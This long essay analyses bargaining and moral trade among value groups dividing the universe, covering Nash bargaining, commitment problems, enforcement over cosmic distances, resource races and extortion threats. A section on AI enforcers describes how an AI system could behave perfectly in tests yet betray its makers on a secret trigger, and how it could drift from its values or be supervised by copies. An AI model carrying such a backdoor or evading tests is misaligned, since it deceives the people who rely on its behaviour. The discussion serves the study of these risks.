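Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both satisfy Nash's first three requirements but differ on the fourth. Suppose two groups with linear views must divide 100 galaxies, and neither gets any unless they agree. Both rules give them 50 each. Now suppose the second group can't use more than 50. Nash's rule still gives each group 50, because the second group has lost only options it wasn't going to get. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first group 67 and the second group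 33, because the first could gain up to 100 and the second only 50.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the fourth requirement with individual monotonicity, which says that if new options let one side do at least as well as before, whatever score the other side gets, and leave the other side's maximum unchanged, the side with the better options shouldn't end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two groups each score 0 without a deal and 1 with complete victory, and their best compromise gives each 0.75. A new technology then lets the first group score 1 while the second scores 0.7. Nash's rule switches to the new option because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, so the second group drops from 0.75 to 0.7 even though its options have improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises both groups to about 0.77, through a lottery between the new option and complete victory for the second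 group.

### A satiable group against a linear one

The choice of bargaining rule matters little when a satiable group bargains with a linear one. Suppose the satiable group needs 0.1 percent of all resources, and its score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it approaches that amount. It has a 10 percent chance of winning a contest for everything, and the linear group has a 90 percent chance. Without a deal, their expected scores are 0.1 and 0.9.

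Nash's rule gives the satiable group all of the 0.1 percent it needs. The satiable group then scores 1, a gain of 0.9, and the linear group scores 0.999, a gain of 0.099. If the satiable group received any less, it would lose a thousand times as many points as the linear group would gain.

The satiable group could gain at most 0.9. The linear group could gain at most 0.0999, by giving the satiable group just enough to score 0.1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each group the same share of its maximum gain, here about 99.1 percent, so the satiable group scores about 0.992 and the linear group about 0.999.

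If both groups had linear views and cared about the same galaxies, neither rule could help them unless fighting would waste resources. Suppose again that a war would destroy a tenth of the galaxies. The groups' expected scores without a deal would be 0.09 and 0.81, and both rules would give each group half of the 0.1 saved by avoiding war, for final scores of 0.14 and 0.86. The weaker group would get more than its 10 percent chance of winning, because the stronger group can't avoid the war unless the weaker one agrees.

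### Bargaining as a bloc

These rules can also give a minority much less than a market would. In the earlier example, a minority that owned 1 percent of everything ended up with 20 percent of the distant galaxies by trading with a majority that placed 0.05 of its value on them. The majority's members bid against one another until they gained nothing from the deal. If they negotiate as a bloc instead, Nash's rule gives the minority 10.5 percent of those galaxies.

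Once the majority has the whole Milky Way, its score is 1 − 0.05*s*, where *s* is the minority's share of the distant galaxies. Without a deal, the majority scores 0.99 and the minority 0.01. The product of their gains is therefore

(0.01 − 0.05*s*) × (*s* − 0.01).

The product of the two sides' gains is zero when the minority has 1 percent or 20 percent, and largest halfway between, at 10.5 percent. At that division, the majority's score rises from 0.99 to about 0.995. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same result, because the majority's score falls by the same amount for each distant galaxy it gives up. In a case like this, any rule that meets Nash's first three requirements gives each side half of its maximum gain.

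| Value the majority puts on the distant galaxies | Minority's share at market prices | Minority's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 50.5% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 25.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.5% |

Under Nash's rule, the minority gets all the distant galaxies only if the majority places no more than about 0.005 of its value on them. In a market, the limit is 0.01. A minority that hopes to buy most of the universe would therefore do better to trade with many separate owners than with one government representing them all.

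### Power and timing

A satiable group can lose most of its power before Nash's rule gives it less than it wants. In the example above, the group that needs 0.1 percent of everything would still get that full share if its chance of winning were 1 percent. It would get less only if its chance fell below about 0.2 percent, twice the share it needs. With a 0.1 percent chance, it would score about 0.5. Without gains from trade, a linear group's score equals its chance of winning, so any loss of power lowers its score.

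A side can also get a larger share by offering something the other wants. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. The paperclip faction has twice as much power, so it would expect two-thirds of the resources. Then someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips inside it. The staple faction can offer to make these staples in exchange for more than its third. If a unit of resources spent on the new staples yields half as many paperclips as a unit spent on paperclips alone, Nash's rule gives the staple faction half of the resources. The paperclip faction's score still rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

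The timing of the bargain can matter as well because, as Forethought notes, people who are already rich have different things left to gain.

Suppose a majority values a good life at 9 points and all the distant galaxies at 1 point, while a utilitarian minority values only the galaxies, also at 1 point. The good life uses hardly any resources. If neither side gets anything without a deal, and the majority takes a share *y* of the galaxies, the product of the two sides' gains is (9 + *y*) × (1 − *y*). This is largest when *y* is 0, so the utilitarians get every galaxy. If the majority already has its good life, only the galaxies count as a gain, and the product is *y* × (1 − *y*). This is largest when *y* is one half, so the utilitarians get half the galaxies.

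An early bargain helps the utilitarians only if the majority's good life depends on that bargain. If everyone expects to become rich anyway, the majority gets the good life even without a deal, so it is already part of the disagreement point, and the utilitarians still get half if they bargain today.

A group that expects to grow may prefer to wait. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild animals' suffering is small but could become much larger, so he wouldn't want it to settle early for too little. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Waiting can backfire, as it did when Groupon refused $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

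Negotiation would be extremely slow if it began only after people had settled distant galaxies. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge, sent as digital copies by radio, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. Even a trillion years would allow only about 10,000 rounds, and the expansion of space would reduce that number. Within the Milky Way, a round would take about 100,000 years.

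### Votes and concentrated power

Voting rules can change the result even more, because they affect what happens if nobody makes a deal. Take the majority that puts 0.05 of its value on the distant galaxies:

| What happens without a deal | Minority's share of the distant galaxies under Nash's rule |
|---|---|
| The majority votes to take everything | 0% |
| Each side keeps what it owns, 99 percent and 1 percent | 10.5% |
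| Neither side gets anything until both agree | 100% |

If the majority can take everything by vote, the minority has nothing to offer and would get nothing, even if the majority hardly cared about the distant galaxies. Forethought has a similar worry about bans, since a majority that can forbid something by vote doesn't have to consider how much the loss would matter to those who value it.

If both sides must agree before anyone gets anything, the minority does very well, because Nash's rule gives the two groups equal weight whatever their size. Suppose instead that 100 equally powerful people, 99 from the majority and one from the minority, each bargained for themselves. If they maximised the product of their gains, the minority would get 20 percent, the same as at market prices.

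With three or more groups, some can also join forces against the rest. If any two of three groups could take everything, two might agree to cut out the third, which could then offer one of them a better deal. Tomasik notes that economists have proposed several rules for dividing gains among more than two parties, and that these rules can produce different divisions. He thinks one of them might eventually seem the natural choice.

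Forethought worries that people might vote mainly to show loyalty to their social group, rather than on the issue itself. It also distinguishes between giving people what they want and combining their best guesses about what is right. If 60 percent of people think digital minds matter morally and 40 percent don't, a bargain might protect those minds in some galaxies and not in others, while a vote on the moral question would give one answer for every galaxy. If each voter judged independently and was even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large electorate would almost always choose the right answer. But if most people shared the same mistake, the vote would apply it to every galaxy.

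Bargaining can't help a view that nobody with power holds. Forethought therefore worries that concentrated power would make a very good future less likely. If one person in 1,000 holds the correct view, and power goes to ten people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 1 percent. With 1,000 people the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 percent.

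How widely power is spread matters most when supporters of the correct view can gain a lot from trade. On average, they hold a thousandth of the power however many people share it. If their view is linear and they have nothing to gain from trade, spreading power more widely only makes them more certain to get a small share. But if a small share is enough to get them most of what they value, they mainly need to be among those who bargain. MacAskill also expects people who seize total power to be worse than average, which makes leaving power to a small group look even worse.

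### Is it fair to divide the universe by power?

Tomasik sees no way around power-weighted bargains, though he describes them as "might makes right" and accepts that they conflict with common ideas about fairness and democracy, on which everyone deserves an equal say. A group with a 90 percent chance of taking everything won't settle for half if it values resources linearly and would lose little by fighting. If the weaker group insisted on equal shares, it would be left with its 10 percent chance of winning everything.

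He adds that a group's own values can still count every being equally. Wild animals can't bargain, for example, but animal welfarists can use their share of power on the animals' behalf.

This reply is strongest when two linear groups have little to gain from a deal, because their relative power then determines the division almost completely. When there is more to gain, power only limits the range of divisions both would accept. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the welfarists could score anywhere between 20 and about 45 without giving the ecologists a reason to fight. Tomasik points out that any efficient division in this range can be stable, because once one side insists on its share, the other can only accept what remains or lose the deal. The two sides could therefore choose a division they consider fair without either doing worse than it would expect to by fighting.

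His reply also takes the balance of power as given, although people can change it through laws and institutions before they bargain. The balance matters greatly when one side's view is abhorrent. Tomasik says that any compromise with a farmer who still supports slavery would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because its opponents hold nearly all the power. In a society that slaveholders controlled, the same rule would have given them most of what they wanted.

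## What would make the bargain hold?

In the Milky Way deal, the minority trades for distant galaxies, most of which it can't reach for many millions of years, so the deal is worth making only if it lasts. Everyone has to recognise who owns which galaxies. If the parties have also agreed on conduct, such as a ban on torture, someone has to be able to check whether they comply. Either breaking the deal has to carry a penalty, or something physical has to prevent it. And the parties, or whatever acts for them, have to keep wanting roughly what they wanted at the start.

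Current law doesn't even establish ownership of the galaxies that the parties would trade. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) note that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars 118 states from claiming sovereignty over territory in space. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, expects precedents on Earth to apply to missions to other stars as well. Companies can still own the materials they extract in space. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post about space governance, points out that mining asteroids is legal under US law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space exploration. A bargain over galaxies would have to create the ownership rights that the parties trade, and people who never joined it might not respect those rights.

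### Two kinds of trust

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. He distinguishes factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is doing its part, from counterfactual trust, which is confidence that it wouldn't have done the same thing anyway.

Victoria can't see what Paul eats, and their deal goes on for years, unlike a purchase of fruit, which both sides can check and complete on the spot. Ord suggests that the parties check on each other, for example by looking at donation receipts once a year, and end the deal if either has stopped keeping to it. Both then have a reason to continue, as long as they expect enough future years of benefit.

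They could also put money in escrow, so that whoever breaks the deal loses their deposit. A large deposit can make up for weak monitoring. If cheating is worth $50 to Paul and he has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, any deposit over $500 should deter him. Contract law works in much the same way, since courts make an actor pay for backing out of a film rather than force him to make it.

Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise makes a reliable partner and needs less watching than others. Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, are less reliable. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, it would be wrong for them to carry out their side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. Total utilitarians, the group that stands to gain most from the Milky Way deal, are consequentialists, so their partners would have good reason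 to ask them for strong guarantees.

Counterfactual trust is harder to get. Paul might have given up meat anyway, and he may not know this himself. Ord thinks contract law can do nothing about this problem. Long deals make it worse, because nobody can say what they would otherwise have been doing decades later. He thinks the problem is smallest when a deal lasts a year or so and the parties are friends, or at least people of known character. A permanent division of the universe between strangers would be close to the opposite case.

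How much this matters depends on what the parties trade. A group that buys the title to a galaxy doesn't have to guess what the seller would have done there, because the seller could have kept it out. A group that pays for better treatment of digital minds does have to guess. If the majority was about to improve their treatment anyway, the minority has wasted its money. (Someone might even take up an objectionable practice in order to be paid to stop.)

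### Why a growing party can't promise restraint

Even parties with no secrets from each other can fail to make a lasting deal. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and the clearest case is when a rival is growing stronger.

Suppose one of two groups would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war for everything if it fought now. Its rival is growing faster, and will soon have a 60 percent chance of winning and keep that advantage permanently. In a war, each side would lose a tenth of all the value remaining at the time. If they fight now, the slower-growing group can expect 70 percent of the total value (80 − 10) and the rival 10 percent (20 − 10). Both would do better with a permanent settlement that gave the rival 20 percent.

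But the rival can't make the settlement permanent. Once the rival has grown, the slower group can expect only 30 percent from a war (40 − 10), so the rival can demand 70 percent and get it. Even if a tenth of the total value comes before the change in power, and the rival lets the slower group have all of it, the slower group ends up with only 37 percent (10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90), so it does better by attacking now.

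In general, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the growing side's chances of winning before and after the change. Let *δ* be how much each period counts compared with the one before it, and let *c* be what war costs the declining side, measured in the value of one period. The declining side attacks if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

In the example, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, so the left side is 0.34 and the right side only 0.01.

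Nobody in this example is mistaken or unusually greedy. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may not expect an attack at all. Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to push anyway, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

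A deal can also cause the shift in power that undermines it. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because its leaders thought he would use them to press for more. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in wars against a rising rival, in first strikes, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

The Milky Way deal shifts power on an enormous scale, and the minority could later try to retake the one galaxy it gave up. But it would have little reason to, because one more galaxy would hardly raise its score. The majority would be fairly safe if it could make an invasion use up more resources than a galaxy contains. The danger of conquest is greater between two linear groups of similar size, since each could gain a lot by conquering the other.

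Groups are also likely to grow at different speeds. One with a linear view has reason to reinvest almost everything, while one with a satiable view may stop when it has enough. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* roughly estimates how quickly a small lead could widen around a single star if groups were building Dyson swarms, which are huge numbers of orbiting solar collectors. The machines that build the collectors use the energy collected to make more of them. A rival that noticed four years after this process took off would have to invest about 80 times as much as the first builder to catch up. The collectors could be only millimetres thick, which would make them hard to see from Earth.

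These figures depend on the post's model. One reader objected that rapid growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone built a swarm, and another doubted that anyone could develop so much new technology in secret.

Fearon's remedy is for the growing side to give up some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An expanding moral group could likewise launch probes for slower groups as well as for itself. The expanding group would also benefit if this kept the others from attacking while they still could.

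### Contracts that enforce themselves

Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that groups could trade without trusting each other. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how something like this might work. It mainly argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It also suggests a solution to Fearon's commitment problem. Groups that disagree could design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

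In the example above, both groups would hand over their weapons to an AI system with instructions to hold the growing group to 20 percent. The growing group couldn't demand more later because it would no longer have the weapons to fight for it. Both groups would have to disarm before the balance of power changed, and the AI system would have to remain stronger than either of them.

The parties would first need to record what they had agreed. A written contract can't cover every situation that might arise in a million years. Forethought suggests storing one or more minds instead, either AI systems or detailed computer emulations of human brains. When an unforeseen case came up, an institution could start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it how the agreement applied.

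The record would also have to survive. Digital error correction adds redundant information to stored data so that a computer can find and repair damaged parts. The institution could keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. If each of ten copies independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be 1 in 10³⁰. The remaining dangers would be worldwide disasters and deliberate attacks, which could destroy many copies at once.

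AI systems would then do every job the institution depended on, from producing energy to commanding its forces, so people who turned against it couldn't bring it down by refusing to work. The institution would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping to settle parts of space it didn't control.

The AI systems would also have to stay loyal to the agreement. The institution could regularly reset them to a state it had already tested. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more and report any that seemed to have changed. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original judge, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed.

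Forethought thinks the builders would face an easier version of the alignment problem (making AI systems do what people intend). They wouldn't need AI smarter than humans. They could also use slow and expensive methods, since a dominant institution could stop others from using faster but less reliable systems. But if people deploy AGI widely before solving the problem, misaligned systems might take over before anyone can build such an institution.

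Forethought is more confident about storing the agreement and defending the institution than about keeping AI systems loyal. Leaving aliens aside, it thinks a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in*, published two years later, fills in much of the missing detail, but it has no working example of the institutions it argues are feasible.

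Such technology might even help with counterfactual trust. Forethought points out that testers could learn a lot about someone's motives by talking to thousands of digital copies of them in different situations. Victoria could watch a copy of Paul who had never heard of her offer live through the next few years, and see whether the copy gave up meat. This would be a strange and intrusive way to check on a friend, and the copies might have moral claims of their own.

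### What if the enforcer changes, or serves only one side?

An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. Forethought acknowledges that new experiences might change the system's values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. The meaning of a concept could also shift. For example, if a contract reserves the Milky Way for human beings, someone will eventually have to decide whether that includes descendants who have redesigned their own minds.

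An institution determined enough to prevent such changes could avoid troubling questions, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. This would be a serious loss for moral groups, who would be enforcing a deal between the views they held when they signed it, some of which they might have given up after more thought. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. It suggests that an institution could stay stable while allowing change from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

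But a voting rule can bring back the commitment problem, because a group that grows faster than the others could eventually vote itself a larger share. The parties could prevent this by requiring everyone to agree to any change, but then any group that benefited from a mistake in the original contract could stop the others from correcting it.

An even bigger worry is that one group might secretly control the enforcer. Forethought's institution has uncontested military and economic power, so that group could take everything. Before giving up their weapons, the parties would need to be sure that the institution served all of them. To check, they could watch how it behaved in simulated situations and examine its internal computations.

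Tests might miss some kinds of betrayal. Forethought notes that certain inputs are very hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the prime factors of an extremely large number. An AI system could behave perfectly in every test and betray its makers only when it received the right factors. A group that helped to build the enforcer could plant a trigger like this and keep the factors to itself. The other groups would want to inspect the system with tools they had built themselves, and they would need experts as good as those of the group they suspected, which a small minority might not have.

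Forethought also assumes that most of the world's military and economic powers have already agreed to set up the institution. If they have, AI might make their agreement last far longer than any human government could. But this does much less to explain how they would reach that agreement, or why a majority that could build an enforcer alone would give a minority any say in its design.

### Checking up on a distant galaxy

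If no enforcer travels with the settlers, the groups will have to supervise one another from a distance. In Tomasik's supercluster congress, the edge is 55 million light-years away, so each exchange with it takes 110 million years. His estimate of 10,000 exchanges in a trillion years is probably far too high.

The reason is the expansion of space, which his estimate leaves out. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that, about 150 billion years from now, nobody will be able to travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. That leaves time for about 1,400 exchanges at 110 million years each, and fewer as the distances grow. Each galaxy's inhabitants could fit in more by sending new representatives before the old ones returned, but each exchange would then carry less new information.

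Sending the messages is probably the easy part. Tomasik cites an estimate that a radio signal with an effective power of 22 terawatts would be detectable from 720 light-years away. The range grows with the square root of the power, so a signal could cross 55 million light-years directly with about 0.03 percent of the Sun's output. Relay stations along the route would reduce the power needed.

It is much harder to find out whether a distant group is keeping its promises. A telescope might show how much of a galaxy's starlight the group was using, but not whether the minds in its computers were happy. Tomasik considers sending inspectors, then asks what would stop the local rulers from destroying them. The rulers might have to prove at the next congress that they had left the inspectors alone, and he doubts that anyone could check the proof.

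Penalties would also come very late. Victoria and Paul keep to their deal partly because either could end it next year. A group at the edge of the supercluster could break its promises for 110 million years before any response from the centre reached it. If it discounted the future even slightly, it would hardly care about a penalty that far away, so the threat of ending cooperation would work only on extremely patient groups.

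People have traded over slow connections before, and according to The Space Review, merchants set their prices to reflect the risk that a voyage might not return. Moral groups could discount risky promises in the same way. If a promise to treat digital minds decently had a 20 percent chance of failing in distant galaxies, a group that cared about those minds might offer four-fifths of what it would give for a promise sure to be kept. Discounting makes less sense if failure could mean something far worse than no deal, such as torture on a huge scale.

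### Three ways to divide the universe before departure

Because of these difficulties, Tomasik expects most bargaining after settlement to happen locally. If the groups divide the universe before the first probes leave, they could take separate territories, send one agreed mixture everywhere, or place members of every faction in every galaxy.

Separate territories preserve the gains that arise when groups care about different places, and each group needs little help from the others once it has settled. But a fast-growing group might settle more than its share before anyone could object. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce promises about how a group treats the minds in its own territory.

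Producing one agreed mixture of goods everywhere would prevent that kind of cheating, but the groups would lose the gains from using different galaxies for different things. They might avoid this loss by giving every probe the same instructions, such as to build a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and a utilitarian one everywhere else. Each probe would then carry a copy of the contract and the means to enforce it.

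Whether the bargain holds depends on the instructions surviving without supervision, and experts disagree about whether they would. Tomasik thinks it would be very hard to preserve the goals of complex, learning AI systems for billions of years. He expects goals to diverge between galaxies that don't communicate, perhaps until the galaxies come into conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that error correction could preserve each expedition's original goals. If two expeditions had developed different methods during a long separation, they could settle their differences by a procedure that both had carried from the start.

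If every faction were present in every galaxy, the bargain would rely less on perfect copying. Deep ecologists and animal welfarists in the same galaxy could watch each other and respond much sooner than a distant congress could. But one faction might wipe out the others locally, and Tomasik doubts that the rest of the supercluster could confirm this had happened or send a police force to put it right.

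Groups may also disagree about which kind of failure is worse. Suppose mixed factions have a 1 percent chance of a takeover in each galaxy, independently of the others. Suppose also that a shared set of instructions has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that ruins every galaxy. A linear group expects to lose 1 percent either way. A satiable group that needs only one good galaxy out of billions would much prefer the mixed factions, because it would almost certainly get one.

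### Would a race use up the galaxies?

If the groups don't agree before they set out, they may race each other for resources. The economist Robin Hanson described this danger in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), in which competing colonists evolve to spread as fast as they can. These colonists might take apart whole solar systems to build slightly faster rockets, which would leave much less for anyone to enjoy.

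Carl Shulman has argued that careless colonists would have almost no advantage over careful ones. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. The first can copy the second's strategy, expanding at nearly full speed until it reaches the farthest accessible galaxies, and create happy lives afterwards.

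Its probes would need extra instructions about what to do later, but any probe that can build an industry around a new star already has to carry enormous amounts of data. Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more.

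The argument relies on the limited size of the accessible universe. If colonists could travel outwards forever, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let the faster ones surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond. But the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before such a small difference matters much. Colonists also have less reason to burn resources as the universe fills up, and no reason to burn the last galaxies they reach.

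This shows that a patient group could keep its share, but the race could still waste resources. Suppose two equal groups compete for 100 galaxies, and each can spread faster by burning a tenth of the resources it gets. If neither does, each gets 50 galaxies. If only one does, it reaches 60 galaxies and keeps the equivalent of 54, while the other gets 40. If both do, each ends up with the equivalent of 45. Each group does better by burning whatever the other does, so both burn and lose a tenth of what they could have had. A binding agreement on shares would save that tenth. Some hurry would still make sense, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

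Shulman's careful colonists also need patience, stable goals and the ability to hold what they settle. If they had to spend most of their resources on defence, they would have little left for happy lives.

### Does attack or defence have the advantage?

Fearon compares two groups that lack a common enforcer to gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the victim of a successful ambush can't retaliate.

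Whether a division of territory can last without an enforcer depends on how much a group can gain by striking first. Suppose two equally strong groups would each lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything in a war, whoever won. If the group that attacks first wins 90 percent of the time, each can expect 80 percent by attacking first, and no division can give both that much. If the first attacker wins only 30 percent of the time, each can expect 20 percent, so any division that gives each group at least 20 percent is safe. Fearon doubts that real first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every deal. More often, they leave fewer deals that would hold, which makes war more likely when something else goes wrong.

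Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage between stars. An attacker moving at 99 percent of the speed of light from 100 light-years away would arrive only about a year after the light from its launch, so the defenders would have little warning. But the attacker would have to bring everything with it, while the defenders would have a whole star's energy. *AGI and Lock-in* leaves the question open when it discusses meetings with aliens. If nobody could threaten settled territory, its owners could keep it indefinitely, but if invasion or destruction were possible, the outcome would be hard to predict.

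A strong defence would make ownership secure even if one group grew much larger than the rest. It would also stop outsiders from enforcing rules about what happened inside a group's own galaxies. A group that wanted to ban torture everywhere would therefore have to get the ban, and some means of enforcing it, into the probes before they left.

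## What do threats do to the gains?

The technology that would let moral groups rely on each other's promises would also make their threats believable. A threat is a commitment to make things worse by another party's values unless that party concedes something. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about whether animals are mistreated, and Alice doesn't. She can commit to mistreating many animals unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

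If Alice instead offers to protect some animals for a fee, Bob can turn her down and be no worse off than he would have been without her.

Comparing the world with and without Alice doesn't settle every case, though. Paul, the meat-eater in Ord's example, ate meat before he made any deal with Victoria. She might think there would be less suffering if he had never existed, but his offer to become a vegetarian isn't a threat. It helps to ask what each person would do if the one they are bargaining with didn't exist. Paul would still eat meat if there were no Victoria, but Alice would have no reason to mistreat animals if there were no Bob. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a threatened action as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in.

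Suppose Tomasik's factions run painful algorithms because these work well, then ask for payment to switch. By this test, that isn't a threat, but running extra ones to raise the price would be. An outsider might struggle to tell which they were doing.

Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop doing something he likes. MacAskill worries less about these cases because, for the same sacrifice, Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by causing a specific harm than by destroying or withholding something good.

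### Why the power to commit helps extortion too

Suppose Alice and Bob each speak for a group with 50 galaxies. Both groups have linear views and consider each other's projects worthless, so they have nothing to trade. But Alice could use one of her galaxies for something Bob considers as bad as losing 20 of his own.

If Alice can't commit herself to carrying out her threat, Bob can ignore it. Once he has refused, she would lose a galaxy by carrying it out and gain nothing. But if a contract or a machine will carry it out automatically, he would lose the equivalent of 20 galaxies by refusing, so he would do better to give her anything less than that.

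Honest trade needs the same power to commit as threats do, so abolishing binding commitments would stop many good deals along with the threats. A system that enforced only the good deals would need a reliable way to recognise threats.

### How rivals would choose their threats

Nash's original model took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) lets the parties influence it. Each side first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree. Once both know the threats, each demands a share. They get what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and otherwise both carry out their threats. The disagreement point is therefore the outcome if both threats are carried out, and the parties divide the gains from there by the Nash solution.

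Without threats, Alice and Bob keep 50 galaxies each. If Alice threatens to use one galaxy for harm and they fail to agree, she is left with 49 and Bob with the equivalent of 30. That makes 79 in total, while an agreement would preserve all 100. They can transfer galaxies one for one, so Nash's rule splits the difference of 21 equally. Alice gets 59.5 and Bob gets 40.5, so she gains 9.5 galaxies without carrying out the threat.

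If one galaxy of harm is as bad for Bob as *k* galaxies of his own projects are good, Alice gains (*k* − 1)/2 galaxies for each galaxy she commits to the threat. When *k* is 1, she gains nothing. When *k* is 100, she can take 49.5 of Bob's 50 galaxies by committing one of hers. Others can therefore extort more from a group that objects more strongly to bad outcomes.

If Bob can make the same threat against Alice, neither gains an advantage and each keeps 50 galaxies. But if they fail to agree, the threats would leave each with the equivalent of 29 galaxies instead of 50.

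In Nash's model, bargainers who know the threats and the available deals always reach an agreement, because they can find a deal that both prefer to carrying the threats out. The threats still have to be binding, even though neither side would want to carry them out if the talks failed. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties who can sign contracts deal with each other repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting.

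A group can lose most of its resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats. That would put them in the same position as Bob when only Alice makes a threat.

### Why anyone would carry out a threat

A threatener executes a threat when the other party doesn't concede, which can happen because the threatener misjudged that party's resolve. Suppose Alice demands 10 galaxies from Bob, and carrying out her threat would use up one of her own. If Bob's chance of giving in is *q*, she gains 10*q* − (1 − *q*) galaxies on average, which is positive when *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. So Alice would make the threat even if she expected nine out of ten targets to refuse, and she would cause the harm in those nine cases. Harms that take few resources to cause are especially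 dangerous because the threatener loses little by guessing wrong.

Two sides can also make commitments that clash. In the game of Chicken, each player chooses to dare or to swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which, if one player dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. A player who visibly commits to daring makes swerving the other's best choice, so both have a reason to commit first. If both hurry, they may both commit to daring before either can see the other's commitment. This is more likely over long distances, since news of a commitment can take years to travel between stars.

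Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies parties who bargain repeatedly. They can commit to their demands by burning bridges or making public announcements, and if the demands are incompatible, both get nothing in that round. Each agreement becomes the status quo for later rounds, so a party may refuse even a small concession, at the risk of a breakdown, to avoid weakening its future position. Groups that expected to share the universe for billions of years would have a strong reason to refuse such concessions.

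Fear of a breakdown can also be a disadvantage. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always adds to the risk that talks collapse. The more risk-averse side gets a smaller share. A group could avoid appearing weak by adopting a policy of never conceding. If Bob has such a policy and Alice learns of it before she commits to a threat, she has nothing to gain from threatening him. But if she has already committed, or wrongly thinks he is bluffing, the policy guarantees that the threat is carried out.

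### How much value could executed threats destroy?

Suppose a share *s* of all resources goes to executed threats, and the rest goes to the best possible uses on some view. If a bad weighs *k* times as much as a good that uses the same resources, the value of the future is

(1 − *s*) − *ks*,

where 1 is the value of using everything well. The table shows how quickly this falls as bads get heavier:

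| Weight of a bad (*k*) | Value if 1% of resources goes to executed threats | Share of resources that would cut value to half | Share that would cut it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.5% | 0.99% |

If *k* is 10, executed threats that use 1 percent of resources leave a future just short of near-best. If *k* is 100, they make it slightly worse than nothing. On a linear view, a certain loss of 1 percent of resources to executed threats is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all resources to them, so even a small risk of a future full of executed threats matters a great deal.

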